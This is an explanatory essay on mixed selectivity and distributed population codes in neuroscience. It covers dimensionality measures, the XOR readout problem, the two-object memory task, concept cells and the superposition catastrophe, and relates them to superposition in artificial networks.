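# Mixed selectivity and distributed population codes in neuroscience, and what they tell us about superposition in artificial networks

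## Neurons, populations and the measures used to describe them

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing changes with more than one variable in an experiment, such as both the picture an animal is viewing and the rule it must apply to that picture. Physiologists first worked out the idea in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that monkeys and humans rely on to follow rules and hold things in mind. They have since reported such cells in parietal cortex, the hippocampus and the olfactory system, and *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes mixing as the emerging norm in many brain areas. In a distributed population code, the joint activity of many neurons carries the information about a variable, and no single cell carries all of it.

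Researchers agree that such cells exist but disagree about whether they serve a purpose and, if so, what it is. Units in artificial neural networks also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers who study those networks have developed their own theory of why.

### One table, two spaces

Nearly every quantity in this literature is computed from a table of firing rates, with a row for each of N neurons and a column for each of M conditions. A condition is one experimental situation, such as a particular picture shown under a particular rule. To fill in each entry, the experimenter counts the neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) in some window of the trial and averages over repetitions. Laboratories often record a few neurons per session and combine them into one table afterwards, which keeps the averages but loses any tendency of two neurons to fluctuate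 together from trial to trial.

A column holds N numbers, one rate per neuron, which together mark a point in activity space, a space with one axis per neuron. M conditions give M points, and their arrangement is called the geometry of the representation. A row holds M numbers, the response profile of one neuron, and marks a point in a second space with one axis per condition. If the neurons form clumps in this second space, the population is categorical, meaning its neurons fall into distinct groups with similar profiles. If they spread out without clumps, Kaufman and colleagues call the population category-free. They regard the two as ends of a continuum.

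Categorical and category-free populations can each have few dimensions or many. The two spaces constrain each other, though, because a matrix's row rank equals its column rank. If a population has five groups of neurons that respond identically within each group, it cannot span more than five dimensions, however many neurons each group contains.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

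In a made-up task with two binary variables, picture and rule, a monkey sees picture A or B. Under rule 1 it must press left for A and right for B, and under rule 2 it must do the reverse. Four invented neurons, with firing rates in spikes per second, cover the relevant cases.

| Neuron | A, rule 1 | A, rule 2 | B, rule 1 | B, rule 2 | Selectivity for picture and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Pure |
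| 2 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 | Linear mixed |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nonlinear mixed |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Nonlinear mixed |

Neuron 1 has pure selectivity because its response depends only on the picture. Neuron 2 has linear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response is a sum of separate effects of picture and rule. Every entry in its row equals 10, plus 10 if the picture is A, plus 5 if the rule is 2. Neuron 3 fires above its baseline for only one combination of picture and rule. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which the response to a combination differs from the sum of the separate effects. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, point out that the "grandmother cell", which fires only for one highly specific thing, is a special case of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

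Because real firing rates are noisy, experimenters need a statistical test, usually a two-way analysis of variance. It splits a neuron's responses into an overall mean, a main effect of each variable, and an interaction term for whatever remains. For neuron 3, the overall mean is 12.5, picture A adds 2.5 (B subtracts 2.5), and rule 1 adds 2.5 (rule 2 subtracts 2.5). These sum to predicted rates of 17.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 7.5. The interaction is the difference between the actual and predicted rates, which is 2.5 in each case, twice above the prediction and twice below. For neuron 2, the prediction is exact. The test then compares the size of the interaction with the scatter between repeated trials.

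Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, ran this test on two monkeys that had to judge whether two squares, flashed three seconds apart, appeared in the same place. The two variables were a square's location and whether it came first or second. The interaction was significant in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). At the conventional threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty neurons with no interaction would pass by chance, which would give about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons. The prefrontal count is above the chance level but the parietal count is not, so this test gives no reason to think that parietal neurons mixed these two variables nonlinearly.

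Noise also distorts other measures. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) measures nonlinearity by how much one variable's effect on the firing rate differs between the two values of the other variable. The index is the absolute value of that difference divided by the sum of the rates in the four conditions. Linear mixing should give 0, but shuffled data gave about 0.2 because taking the absolute value turns any noise into a positive score. Neuron 3 scores exactly 0.2, which would have been about chance level in that recording.

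Laboratories also define nonlinear mixed selectivity differently. Dang and colleagues count any cell with a significant interaction. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (2021) also requires both main effects, which excludes neuron 4 because its average rate is 15 for either picture and 15 for either rule. There is a reason to exclude it, since neuron 4 fires at 20 whenever the correct response is a left press and at 10 whenever it is a right press. Its response is therefore purely selective for action, although it is maximally nonlinear when described by picture and rule.

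Kaufman and colleagues make the same observation about cells that respond to both the size and the probability of a reward. If the experimenter uses "action value" as the variable instead, the mixing may vanish. Whether a neuron counts as mixed therefore depends on which variables the experimenter chose. The arrangement of the columns in activity space doesn't depend on that choice, which is a large part of why the field moved from classifying cells to measuring populations.

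The term "mixed selectivity" can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, use it to mean nonlinear mixing and say that linear mixing appears only marginally. But *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (2018) reports that most prefrontal cells that mixed location and expected reward did so linearly. Kaufman and colleagues list the frequency of nonlinear mixing as still unclear, and these conflicting reports support them.

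### Readouts and coding levels

A linear readout takes a weighted sum of population activity and compares it with a threshold, which makes it a crude model of one downstream neuron. Information that a linear readout can extract from a population could in principle be extracted by a single cell in one step. Other information needs further processing first. Geometrically, the weights and threshold define a flat boundary in activity space, and the readout's output depends on which side of the boundary the activity falls.

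A dichotomy is a division of the conditions into two groups that a readout must tell apart. The four conditions in the table allow three balanced dichotomies, with two conditions on each side: by picture, by rule, and by correct action. Eight conditions allow 35 balanced dichotomies. Most of these do not correspond to anything an experimenter would name, but they are still included in the count.

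The coding level is the fraction of neurons active for a typical input, and a sparse code has a low coding level. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds et al., 2019) places codes on a scale from local to dense. A local code activates one neuron per input, so N neurons can represent at most N inputs. A sparse code activates a different small subset of neurons for each input. In a dense code, every neuron helps represent every input, which allows L to the power N patterns if each neuron has L distinguishable activity levels, but also causes crosstalk. Ten on-off neurons give 10 patterns with one active, 45 with two active, and 1,024 with no restriction.

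A fruit fly stores memories of odours in about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) notes that if each cell encoded one odour, the fly could encode only 2,000 odours and would miss one whenever its cell failed to fire. A very dense code makes similar odours hard to tell apart. For neurons that mix their inputs, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) treat this balance as set by the coding level, the fraction of neurons active for a given stimulus, in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*.

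One common index of sparseness runs from 0 for a fully dense code to 1 for a local one. It rescales the effective number of active neurons, which is the square of the summed rates divided by the sum of the squared rates. If two of ten neurons fire equally and the rest are silent, the effective number is 2, and if all ten fire equally it is 10. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (2024) applies the index to columns of the activity table, to measure how few neurons respond to one stimulus, and to rows, to measure how few stimuli drive one neuron. Beyeler and colleagues warn that low activity in a brain area does not establish that the area implements sparse coding, which is a specific theory of how a network describes its input as a sum of a few learned parts.

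### Three ways to count dimensions

Embedding dimensionality is the number of axes needed to locate the population's responses to all conditions. Neurons 1 and 2 place the four conditions at the corners of a parallelogram, which is flat, so the answer is 2. Add neuron 3 and one corner lifts off the sheet. The four points now form a tetrahedron and the answer is 3, the most that four points can reach. (Some authors estimate dimensionality from the number of dichotomies that a readout can carry out, and their maximum for four conditions is 4, because the adjustable threshold contributes one more.)

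Kaufman and colleagues state the general rule that if every rate depends linearly on V variables, the points span V dimensions, however many neurons there are. Spanning more than V dimensions requires nonlinear mixing, and the nonlinear parts also have to differ from cell to cell, because a thousand copies of neuron 3 add only as many dimensions as one copy.

With real data the plain count breaks down. Noise nudges every point off every sheet, and the embedding dimensionality of a noisy recording comes out near its maximum whatever the brain is doing. The participation ratio is a graded count that copes better. Compute the covariance matrix of the population's activity and take its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal axes. Then divide the square of their sum by the sum of their squares:

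PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 36/18 = 2. The ratio is below 3 because the activity is spread unevenly across the three axes. The formula is the same as the one for the effective number of active neurons, with variances in place of firing rates. For the four neurons in the table, the embedding dimensionality is 3 and the participation ratio is about 2.2.

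The participation ratio can undercount the dimensions available to a readout. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1.04, close to the value for a single dimension. A readout can still use either small axis by putting large weights on it, provided the noise along that axis is smaller still.

Shattering dimensionality directly measures how useful a population's activity is to a readout. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, define it as the performance of a linear decoder averaged over all balanced dichotomies. They also describe it as the number of ways a linear decoder can separate the conditions, but they compute the average. The name is a little unfortunate for that average, which is an accuracy between chance (0.5) and 1. With neurons 1 and 2, a linear decoder can separate the conditions by picture and by rule.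 For the dichotomy by action, no flat boundary gets more than three of the four conditions right, so the average can be at most (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. Adding neuron 3 or neuron 4 lets the decoder separate the conditions by action too.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

In neuroscience, a feature is usually a property of the world. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, treat it as one dimension along which the experimental situation could vary. They note that a response sensitive to several features is specific only to their combination. Researchers who study artificial networks use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, and they usually take it to be a direction in activity space.

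A polysemantic neuron is a unit, typically in an artificial network, that responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a population represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, and a readout can still recover the features. The smallest example is three features on two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features introduce when one feature is read. Mixed selectivity does not require superposition, since neurons 1 and 2 have mixed selectivity but represent only two variables.

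### From single cells to populations

For much of the twentieth century, physiologists recorded one neuron at a time and searched for the stimulus that made it respond most strongly. Vaccari and colleagues trace the assumption that a population must divide into classes of cells, each specialised for its own variable, to this practice. Horace Barlow stated the single-neuron view most sharply in *Single units and sensation* (1972). He proposed that a perception corresponds to activity in a small fraction of a very large number of high-level neurons, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as what a word denotes. He expected several such cells to be active at once, so his proposal differs from the grandmother-cell theory, though people often confuse the two. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) describes how that theory was repeatedly rejected and revived, most famously after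 recordings of human neurons that responded to different pictures of one celebrity and to her written name. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led that work, does not believe that these neurons are grandmother cells as originally conceived.

A well-known counterexample to the idea that each cell has one meaning comes from motor cortex. In *Neuronal population coding of movement direction* (1986), Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner recorded cells that each fired most for arm movements in a preferred direction and gradually less for directions further away, so the firing rate of any one cell left the movement ambiguous. They gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled it by the change in the cell's firing, and added up the arrows. The sum, which they called the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the monkey's arm movement. Each coordinate of this vector is a weighted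 sum of the cells' changes in firing.

In *Neural activity in the primate prefrontal cortex during associative learning* (1998), Asaad, Rainer and Miller trained monkeys to look left or right in response to particular pictures, then repeatedly reversed the pairing. Single prefrontal cells reflected both the picture and the response that went with it. *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules* (Wallis, Anderson and Miller, 2001) reported cells whose firing also depended on the rule in force. Kaufman and colleagues observe that physiologists had encountered mixing well before this under other names. They called it a "gain field" in parietal cortex, where eye position scales a cell's visual response, and "tolerance" for irrelevant changes in the image in visual areas.

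Neuroscientists explain these cells in six main ways. Some argue that neurons mix variables nonlinearly because the extra dimensions let a simple readout pick out almost any grouping of conditions. Others hold that neurons specialise, and that much apparent mixing comes from recording the wrong variables or averaging over distinct cell types. Theorists of sensory cortex propose that neurons form a sparse code, in which a few active cells out of many describe each natural image or sound. Work on the cerebellum and the insect brain suggests that brains expand inputs into a much larger layer, where similar inputs become easier to separate. Many motor cortex researchers think a few shared variables drive the whole population, which would make the odd tuning of single cells a by-product. A more recent view is that the geometry of population activity reflects a trade-off between flexibility and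 generalisation, the ability of a readout trained in some conditions to work in others.

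## The view that neurons mix variables to gain dimensions

*Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) starts from the finding that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of the neurons sampled at random from its prefrontal cortex. If each of those cells did a single job, the monkey could learn only two or three tasks before running out of prefrontal neurons, so Fusi, Miller and Rigotti conclude that the same cells must serve many tasks. Cells could do this while mixing variables only linearly, but the three researchers and their colleagues make a further claim. They argue that cells which mix variables nonlinearly, each in its own way, spread the conditions of a task over many dimensions, and that a simple readout can then learn almost any response to those conditions.

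### The XOR problem

Suppose one neuron's rate is S, which is 0 or 1 depending on which of two stimuli is present, and another's is C, which is 0 or 1 depending on the context. Both neurons have pure selectivity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) give a natural example in *Mixed selectivity*. A mouse smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath (C), a sign that this food is safe, and later comes across one of the two fruits (S). It should eat the fruit if it matches the smell.

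A readout neuron can answer yes or no in each of the four conditions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible response patterns. This counts each dichotomy twice, with yes and no swapped, and includes "always yes" and "always no". Eight patterns single out one condition from the other three, and a linear readout can produce all of them. Six patterns split the conditions two against two. Four of these six depend only on the stimulus or only on the context, and a linear readout can produce them too. The other two are "yes if S and C differ", which is the exclusive-or function (XOR), and its opposite, "yes if S and C match". No linear readout of the two pure neurons can produce either.

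The proof takes four lines. To detect a match, a readout with weights a and b and threshold t would need

- 0 > t (S and C both 0)
- a + b > t (S and C both 1)
- a < t (only S is 1)
- b < t (only C is 1)

Adding the top two lines gives a + b > 2t, and adding the bottom two gives a + b < 2t. These cannot both be true, so the readout can produce only 14 of the 16 patterns.

Adding a third neuron that fires only when S and C are both 1, so that its rate is S × C, makes it possible to read out XOR. The weighted sum S + C − 2SC equals 1 when the variables differ and 0 when they match, so a threshold of one half separates the two cases. All 16 patterns can now be read out this way, because any function of two binary variables equals a constant plus some multiple of S, some multiple of C and some multiple of SC. The SC part is the interaction term from the analysis of variance, which the pure neurons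 could not provide. A linear mixed neuron wouldn't help, since its rate is already a weighted sum of S and C.

The two pure neurons already carry all the information needed to detect a match, and the third only puts it into a form that one downstream cell can use in a single step. Fusi and colleagues make this point with the retina, which holds all the information an animal needs to recognise an object, although extracting it takes the whole visual system.

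### How the gap widens

With four conditions, only 2 patterns in 16 are out of reach, which hardly seems a reason to organise a brain region differently. The proportion changes quickly, however. Three binary variables coded by pure neurons give 8 conditions and 256 possible patterns, of which a linear readout can produce 104. With four variables it can produce 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. (Cover's counting theorem gives the general relation between dimensions and separable dichotomies.)

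Fusi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of dimensions pure neurons can span, counting the readout's threshold as one. If two variables take k values each, there are k² conditions, but the bound is 2k − 1. With ten values each, pure neurons span at most 19 dimensions for 100 conditions, however many neurons the population has. The same bound applies to neurons that mix the variables linearly.

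Whether a brain needs to pass the ceiling depends on how it learns. Tye and colleagues concede that a network trained on one task may need only a few particular mixed neurons, so it can solve a problem that requires nonlinear mixing without having many dimensions. This is especially likely if each neuron receives a detailed error signal, as units do in artificial networks trained by backpropagation (the standard method, which computes how much each connection contributed to the error). High dimensionality helps when a population does not have enough information about which task it will serve, or when the animal has to switch among many tasks. The animal can then learn a new task by changing only the weights of a readout. Mixed units alone therefore do not show that an artificial network benefits from extra dimensions.

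### The two-object memory task

In 2013 Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and their collaborators tested the idea on recordings that Melissa Warden and Miller had made in monkeys. In each trial a monkey saw one object from a set of four for half a second and, after a one-second delay, a different object from the set, followed by another delay. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw a second sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it had seen, in the same order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two task types make 24 conditions.

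The group analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Many had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to a certain object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mainly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object.

They first tested whether the population held information that a conventional study would miss. In such a study, a neuron counts as selective for task type if its average firing rate differs between recognition and recall trials. They removed this classical selectivity from every neuron by adding noise that made the two averages equal while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then tried to decode the task type from the whole population. Accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose towards the level of the untouched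 data as the monkey saw more objects. The same held when they removed classical selectivity for either object and decoded that object instead.

The made-up neurons in the previous section show how this can work. Neuron 4 averages 15 spikes per second under either rule, so it has no classical selectivity for the rule, and neuron 1 responds only to the picture. Together they identify the rule, because once the picture is known from neuron 1, the rule can be read from neuron 4's rate. But combining them this way requires an XOR. If every neuron has the same average rate in two tasks, so does every weighted sum of their rates, and no single linear readout can separate all the conditions of one task from all those of the other. A decoder has to do more, for instance by identifying the individual condition. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the population distributes information across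 its cells, but weaker evidence that one downstream neuron could use that information directly.

The group tested the readout more directly by estimating how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible dichotomies, or yes-or-no patterns, a linear classifier could produce reliably on trials it had not seen in training. The base-2 logarithm of that number is their estimate of the dimensionality. During the second delay, the estimate for the recorded population rose with the number of neurons until it reached the maximum of 24. The estimate for simulated pure neurons with matched noise stayed below 8. This agrees with the bound, since task type can supply one dimension, each object variable three, and the threshold one. The group also checked whether the dimensions came from cells that each fired for a single condition, which would produce the same count. They found that the code was dense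 and the sparsest responses contributed little.

This result has two limitations. First, the group pooled neurons from different sessions and so lost the trial-to-trial correlations between them. They report that ignoring these correlations made little difference to decoding, but they could test this only partly with these recordings. Second, for populations larger than the recorded one, they made new neurons by relabelling the objects, so that a cell's response to object A, for example, became a new cell's response to object B. This assumes that the brain has counterparts of every recorded cell with the objects swapped, which is some of the diversity that the theory needs. The group did verify that the procedure created no artificial dimensions. The plateau at 24 is best read as an estimate for a large population with the same statistics as the sample.

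Researchers can also count separable dichotomies in artificial networks, where they can record every unit at once and don't need to resample. But without noise, almost any nonlinear layer that is wide enough can separate every dichotomy of a small set of conditions. Researchers can therefore use the count to distinguish two networks only if they add noise or require the readout to separate the groups by some margin.

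### What happens when the monkey makes a mistake

If behaviour depends on these dimensions, there should be fewer of them when the monkey gets the answer wrong. The group could test this only in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in recognition. That left 12 conditions and the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and fell significantly on error trials. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, and the group also ruled out changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single cells and in the coding level as explanations for the drop.

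A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The group then split each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. The gap between correct and error trials remained when they removed the linear part but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. So the collapse came from weaker nonlinear mixing, while the linear part of the code survived.

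They suggest that inputs irrelevant to the task vary from trial to trial and disrupt the mixing. They argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such inputs than pure ones, which affects whether mixing is worthwhile in a noisy brain. This would explain the pattern, but the finding is a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could cause both the mistake and the loss of dimensions. To show that nonlinear mixing is needed for a correct response, researchers would have to disrupt it selectively and find that this causes errors.

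Dang and colleagues looked for the same effect in their location-matching task and did not find it. They measured the interaction with the F ratio from their analysis of variance, and matched the number of correct and error trials for each cell. In prefrontal cortex the average ratio was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials, and in parietal cortex it was 0.96 and 0.94. An F ratio averages about 1 when there is no interaction, so there was almost no interaction on correct trials that could have weakened on error trials. Dang and colleagues also note that low levels of nonlinear mixing may have hidden a further decline, and that they had fewer error trials to work with.

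Their task also did not require nonlinear mixing. In any one session, a second square that did not match the first could appear only at one fixed reference location. A linear readout of pure neurons could therefore detect a mismatch by adding the evidence that the second square was at that location and subtracting the evidence that the first square had been there. The recordings show that monkeys can do a fairly hard memory task with little nonlinear mixing of the variables tested, which is evidence against the idea that complex behaviour in general needs such mixing. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that a linear readout of pure neurons cannot solve.

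### Prefrontal cortex compared with other areas

Under this theory, mixing should be more common where behaviour has to be flexible, and Tye and colleagues do not expect it everywhere. They argue that a cell relaying signals from the eye's light receptors needs fidelity, which a dedicated line with little crosstalk provides. They also contrast the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, with prefrontal cortex. A stimulus that predicts a shock drives roughly 10–15% of amygdala neurons but 30–40% of prefrontal neurons, whose responses stand out less from their background firing.

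Parietal cortex is a closer comparison because it is active in many of the same memory tasks. In the data of Dang and colleagues, prefrontal neurons were more selective overall, which alone could have produced more significant interactions. They therefore resampled the cells to equalize selectivity across the two areas. At the prefrontal level of selectivity, 8.6% of prefrontal and 6.6% of parietal cells mixed location and order nonlinearly. At the parietal level, 6.2% and 4.5% did. When they compared each cell's response during the first square with its response in the following delay, the raw figures were 11.5% and 5.7%.

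The prefrontal excess also grew within a session. As the monkeys learned the reference location and performed better, the average F ratio for the interaction rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal cortex but only from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal cortex. Most of the prefrontal rise came from cells that became selective for the location of the second square. This fits the idea that prefrontal cells acquire mixed selectivity as a task requires it, but the differences are small, and several of the parietal figures are close to the test's 5% false-positive rate. Neither area mixed location with reward above chance. Dang and colleagues suggest that an animal does not need to combine these flexibly, since its goal is to get the reward in every case.

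Mixing appears stronger in other recordings. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct the gaze, while two monkeys performed three tasks in each session. In two of the tasks the monkey watched a cued position for a change in brightness, and in the third it remembered a position and then looked there. The researchers analyzed the recordings with demixed principal component analysis, which uses labels to find axes of population activity that each carry one task variable. Some axes carried task identity alone, but another carried an interaction between task and position, so the population's code for position partly depended on the task.

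Each electrode contact picked up several neurons, but this pooling does not explain the interaction, because adding the spikes of a pure position cell to those of a pure task cell produces only linear mixing. The order of the tasks is a bigger concern. The memory task always came last, because the monkeys refused to do the attention tasks after it, so changes over the session could account for part of the difference between tasks.

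Taylor and Xu found moderate evidence of nonlinear mixing in humans using functional MRI, which measures a blood-flow signal pooled over many neurons. Thirteen people looked at pictures from eight categories while they watched for either an exact repeat or a picture from the wrong category. In ventral visual areas, which are important for recognising objects, the task shifted or rotated the arrangement of the categories in activity space but preserved their relative similarities. In dorsal areas, in the parietal lobe, the task changed those similarities. If neighbouring neurons mixed task and category at random, the nonlinear effects would largely cancel out in such a coarse signal. The researchers therefore infer that neurons with similar mixing sit near one another, which suggests more order than the theory needs.

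### How circuits could produce mixing

Nonlinear mixing doesn't require a special mechanism. Suppose a cell receives 0.6 units of current when S is 1 and 0.6 more when C is 1, and fires only if the total exceeds 1. It fires when both variables are 1 but not when only one is. If the threshold is 0 instead, the firing rate follows the sum of the inputs and the cell has linear mixed selectivity. Tye and colleagues point out that a neuron's ordinary curve of firing rate against input current is nonlinear enough to mix variables nonlinearly, and that its dendrites (the branches that receive its inputs) and synapses add further nonlinearities. The model in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* relies on strongly nonlinear dendrites and random connections, and its neurons become selective for combinations of three or four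 inputs.

Units in artificial networks also sum their inputs and apply a nonlinear function, so Tye and colleagues consider mixed selectivity almost unavoidable in these networks whenever the inputs carry different signals. They trace its use to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early network that could learn, which had an intermediate layer with random connections to its inputs. Random weights give each unit a different combination of inputs, which provides the diversity the theory requires.

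Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, worked out what random connections could achieve in a network that follows rules. In their model, the animal's current rule is an attractor, a pattern of activity that sustains itself until an event pushes the network into another one. Suppose a signal tells the animal to switch between two rules. The signal must turn rule 1 into rule 2 and rule 2 into rule 1, and without it the rule must stay the same. The next state is therefore the XOR of the current state and the signal, so the network needs neurons that respond to combinations of the two.

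Cells with random connections to the rest of the network and to the sensory inputs were enough. On average, the network needed only three times as many of these cells as the number of neurons needed in a network designed by hand for the task. The number grew linearly with the number of events and mental states, as long as each neuron responded to a large proportion of the events. So few cells are enough because the network has to get right only the transitions of its own task, not every dichotomy of its conditions. However, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that random connections would need many more neurons than necessary to build codes in which cells combine nearly all the variables at once. A random network whose cells feed back on one another also carries traces of earlier inputs, and *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal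 Cortex* proposes that its cells can therefore mix present events with past ones.

Real prefrontal neurons, however, do not mix variables purely at random. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the two-object recordings, keeping the 90 cells that fired enough and had enough trials in every condition. They compared these cells with 90 model prefrontal cells. The model's inputs were groups of on-off cells for the task type and for each object in each position, and each model prefrontal cell received randomly weighted connections from about a quarter of them. They also matched the model's noise to the data. The recorded cells had significantly more nonlinear mixing than the model cells.

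They then added a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens the connections from inputs that are active when the receiving cell is active. With only two extra parameters, this version reproduced the amount of mixing, the noise, the density of responses and the degree to which cells fell into clusters. Because the researchers fitted the model to data from monkeys that already knew the task, the fit shows only that such learning could be responsible. The model predicts that mixing changes as an animal trains. Dang and colleagues report that, in an earlier study from their laboratory, nonlinear mixing emerged in prefrontal cortex after monkeys first learned memory tasks, though only in a modest share of cells. A survey of 43 mouse regions provides direct evidence on how much structure cells show in general.

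No circuit could mix every variable with every other. Twenty binary variables make 2²⁰ conditions, so reaching the maximum number of dimensions would take about a million suitably different neurons. Tye and colleagues argue that tasks rarely require this. If one task involves ten of the variables and another task the other ten, the brain needs only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons, provided that something selects the variables relevant to the current task. They propose two ways this selection could happen. A shared rhythm could make the cells that carry the relevant variables easier to excite at the same moments, so that a downstream neuron adds up their signals. Alternatively, a chemical such as dopamine could act only on cells with the right receptors.

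The evidence for the chemical gate is suggestive. In the medial prefrontal cortex, dopamine amplifies signals about punishment in neurons that project to one brainstem region and suppresses neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This shows that a chemical can favour some prefrontal cells over others, but not that it controls which variables they mix.

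## The view that neurons specialise

If mixing makes a population flexible, cells that respond to only one kind of thing need an explanation. Charles Gross and two colleagues described one in 1969, a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects) that responded to images of hands. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues count dozens of similar reports since then in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015). Researchers who think that neurons specialise argue that this benefits the brain because selective cells can hold several items at once without confusing them, and in some circumstances use less energy.

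### Concept cells

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and his collaborators revived the grandmother-cell theory by publishing recordings from eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, the region that contains the hippocampus, to find where their seizures began. Of 993 recorded units (single cells or small clusters of cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, and about 50 of these responded to very different pictures of the same person, animal, landmark or object. One unit fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another fired for pictures of Halle Berry, including some in costume, and for her written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so that unit's response must depend on who the person is.

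These recordings can't show that a cell stands for only one thing, because each session included only about a hundred pictures. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 things and a cell responds to 50 of them, or 1 in 200. In a session of 100 random pictures, about 60% of such cells would respond to none. Of the rest, about three in four would respond to exactly one picture and look like single-concept cells.

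Conversely, a cell that responds to several related things may still be dedicated to one of them. Plaut and McClelland (2010), replying to Bowers, point out that a unit dedicated to one item often responds to similar items too. In a well-known model of reading, the word "blur" strongly activates its own unit but also partly activates the unit for "blue".

### Category-selective regions

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues used functional MRI to identify the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the human brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. Researchers have since mapped areas that prefer bodies, scenes and written words. Contier, Baker and Hebart note in *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024) that damage to such regions can cause selective deficits in recognition. Unlike recordings alone, these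 deficits provide evidence that the regions contribute to behaviour.

An MRI scan measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel that prefers faces could contain mostly face cells, or a minority of face cells among many others. In *A cortical region consisting entirely of face-selective cells* (2006), Doris Tsao and her colleagues used MRI to locate a face patch in monkeys, then recorded from its cells with electrodes. They found that 97% of the visually responsive cells preferred faces. This is probably the best evidence that a patch of cortex specialises at the level of single cells. It doesn't show how the cells together represent a face, and each cell may respond to several facial features.

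### The superposition catastrophe

Christoph von der Malsburg argued in 1986 that distributed patterns become ambiguous when a population has to represent several items at once. For example, if item A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4, then A and B together activate the same four units as C and D together.

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
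|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any one item is easy to identify. But if the population represents apple and boat together, all four units are active, and the same happens with cup and drum, so no readout can recover which pair it was. The code can represent six items, because there are six ways to choose two active units out of four, and six items make 15 pairs. If the units can only be on or off, those 15 pairs produce just five different blends, each shared by three pairs. With one unit per item, the population can represent only four items, but every blend is unambiguous.

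The catastrophe also affects units selective for single features. If the four units stand for red, blue, circle and square, then a red circle with a blue square activates the same units as a red square with a blue circle. *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* describes how these false conjunctions have hampered models of vision that represent stimuli only by firing rates. A cell for "red circle" would solve the problem, but such a cell, like a grandmother cell, has nonlinear mixed selectivity, so the argument supports selectivity for whole items, not single features. Von der Malsburg favoured a different solution, in which cells that represent the same item fire in synchrony.

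In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, to represent several words at once on the same units. The network developed units that each stood for one letter or one word, and it developed more of them when it had to represent more words at once.

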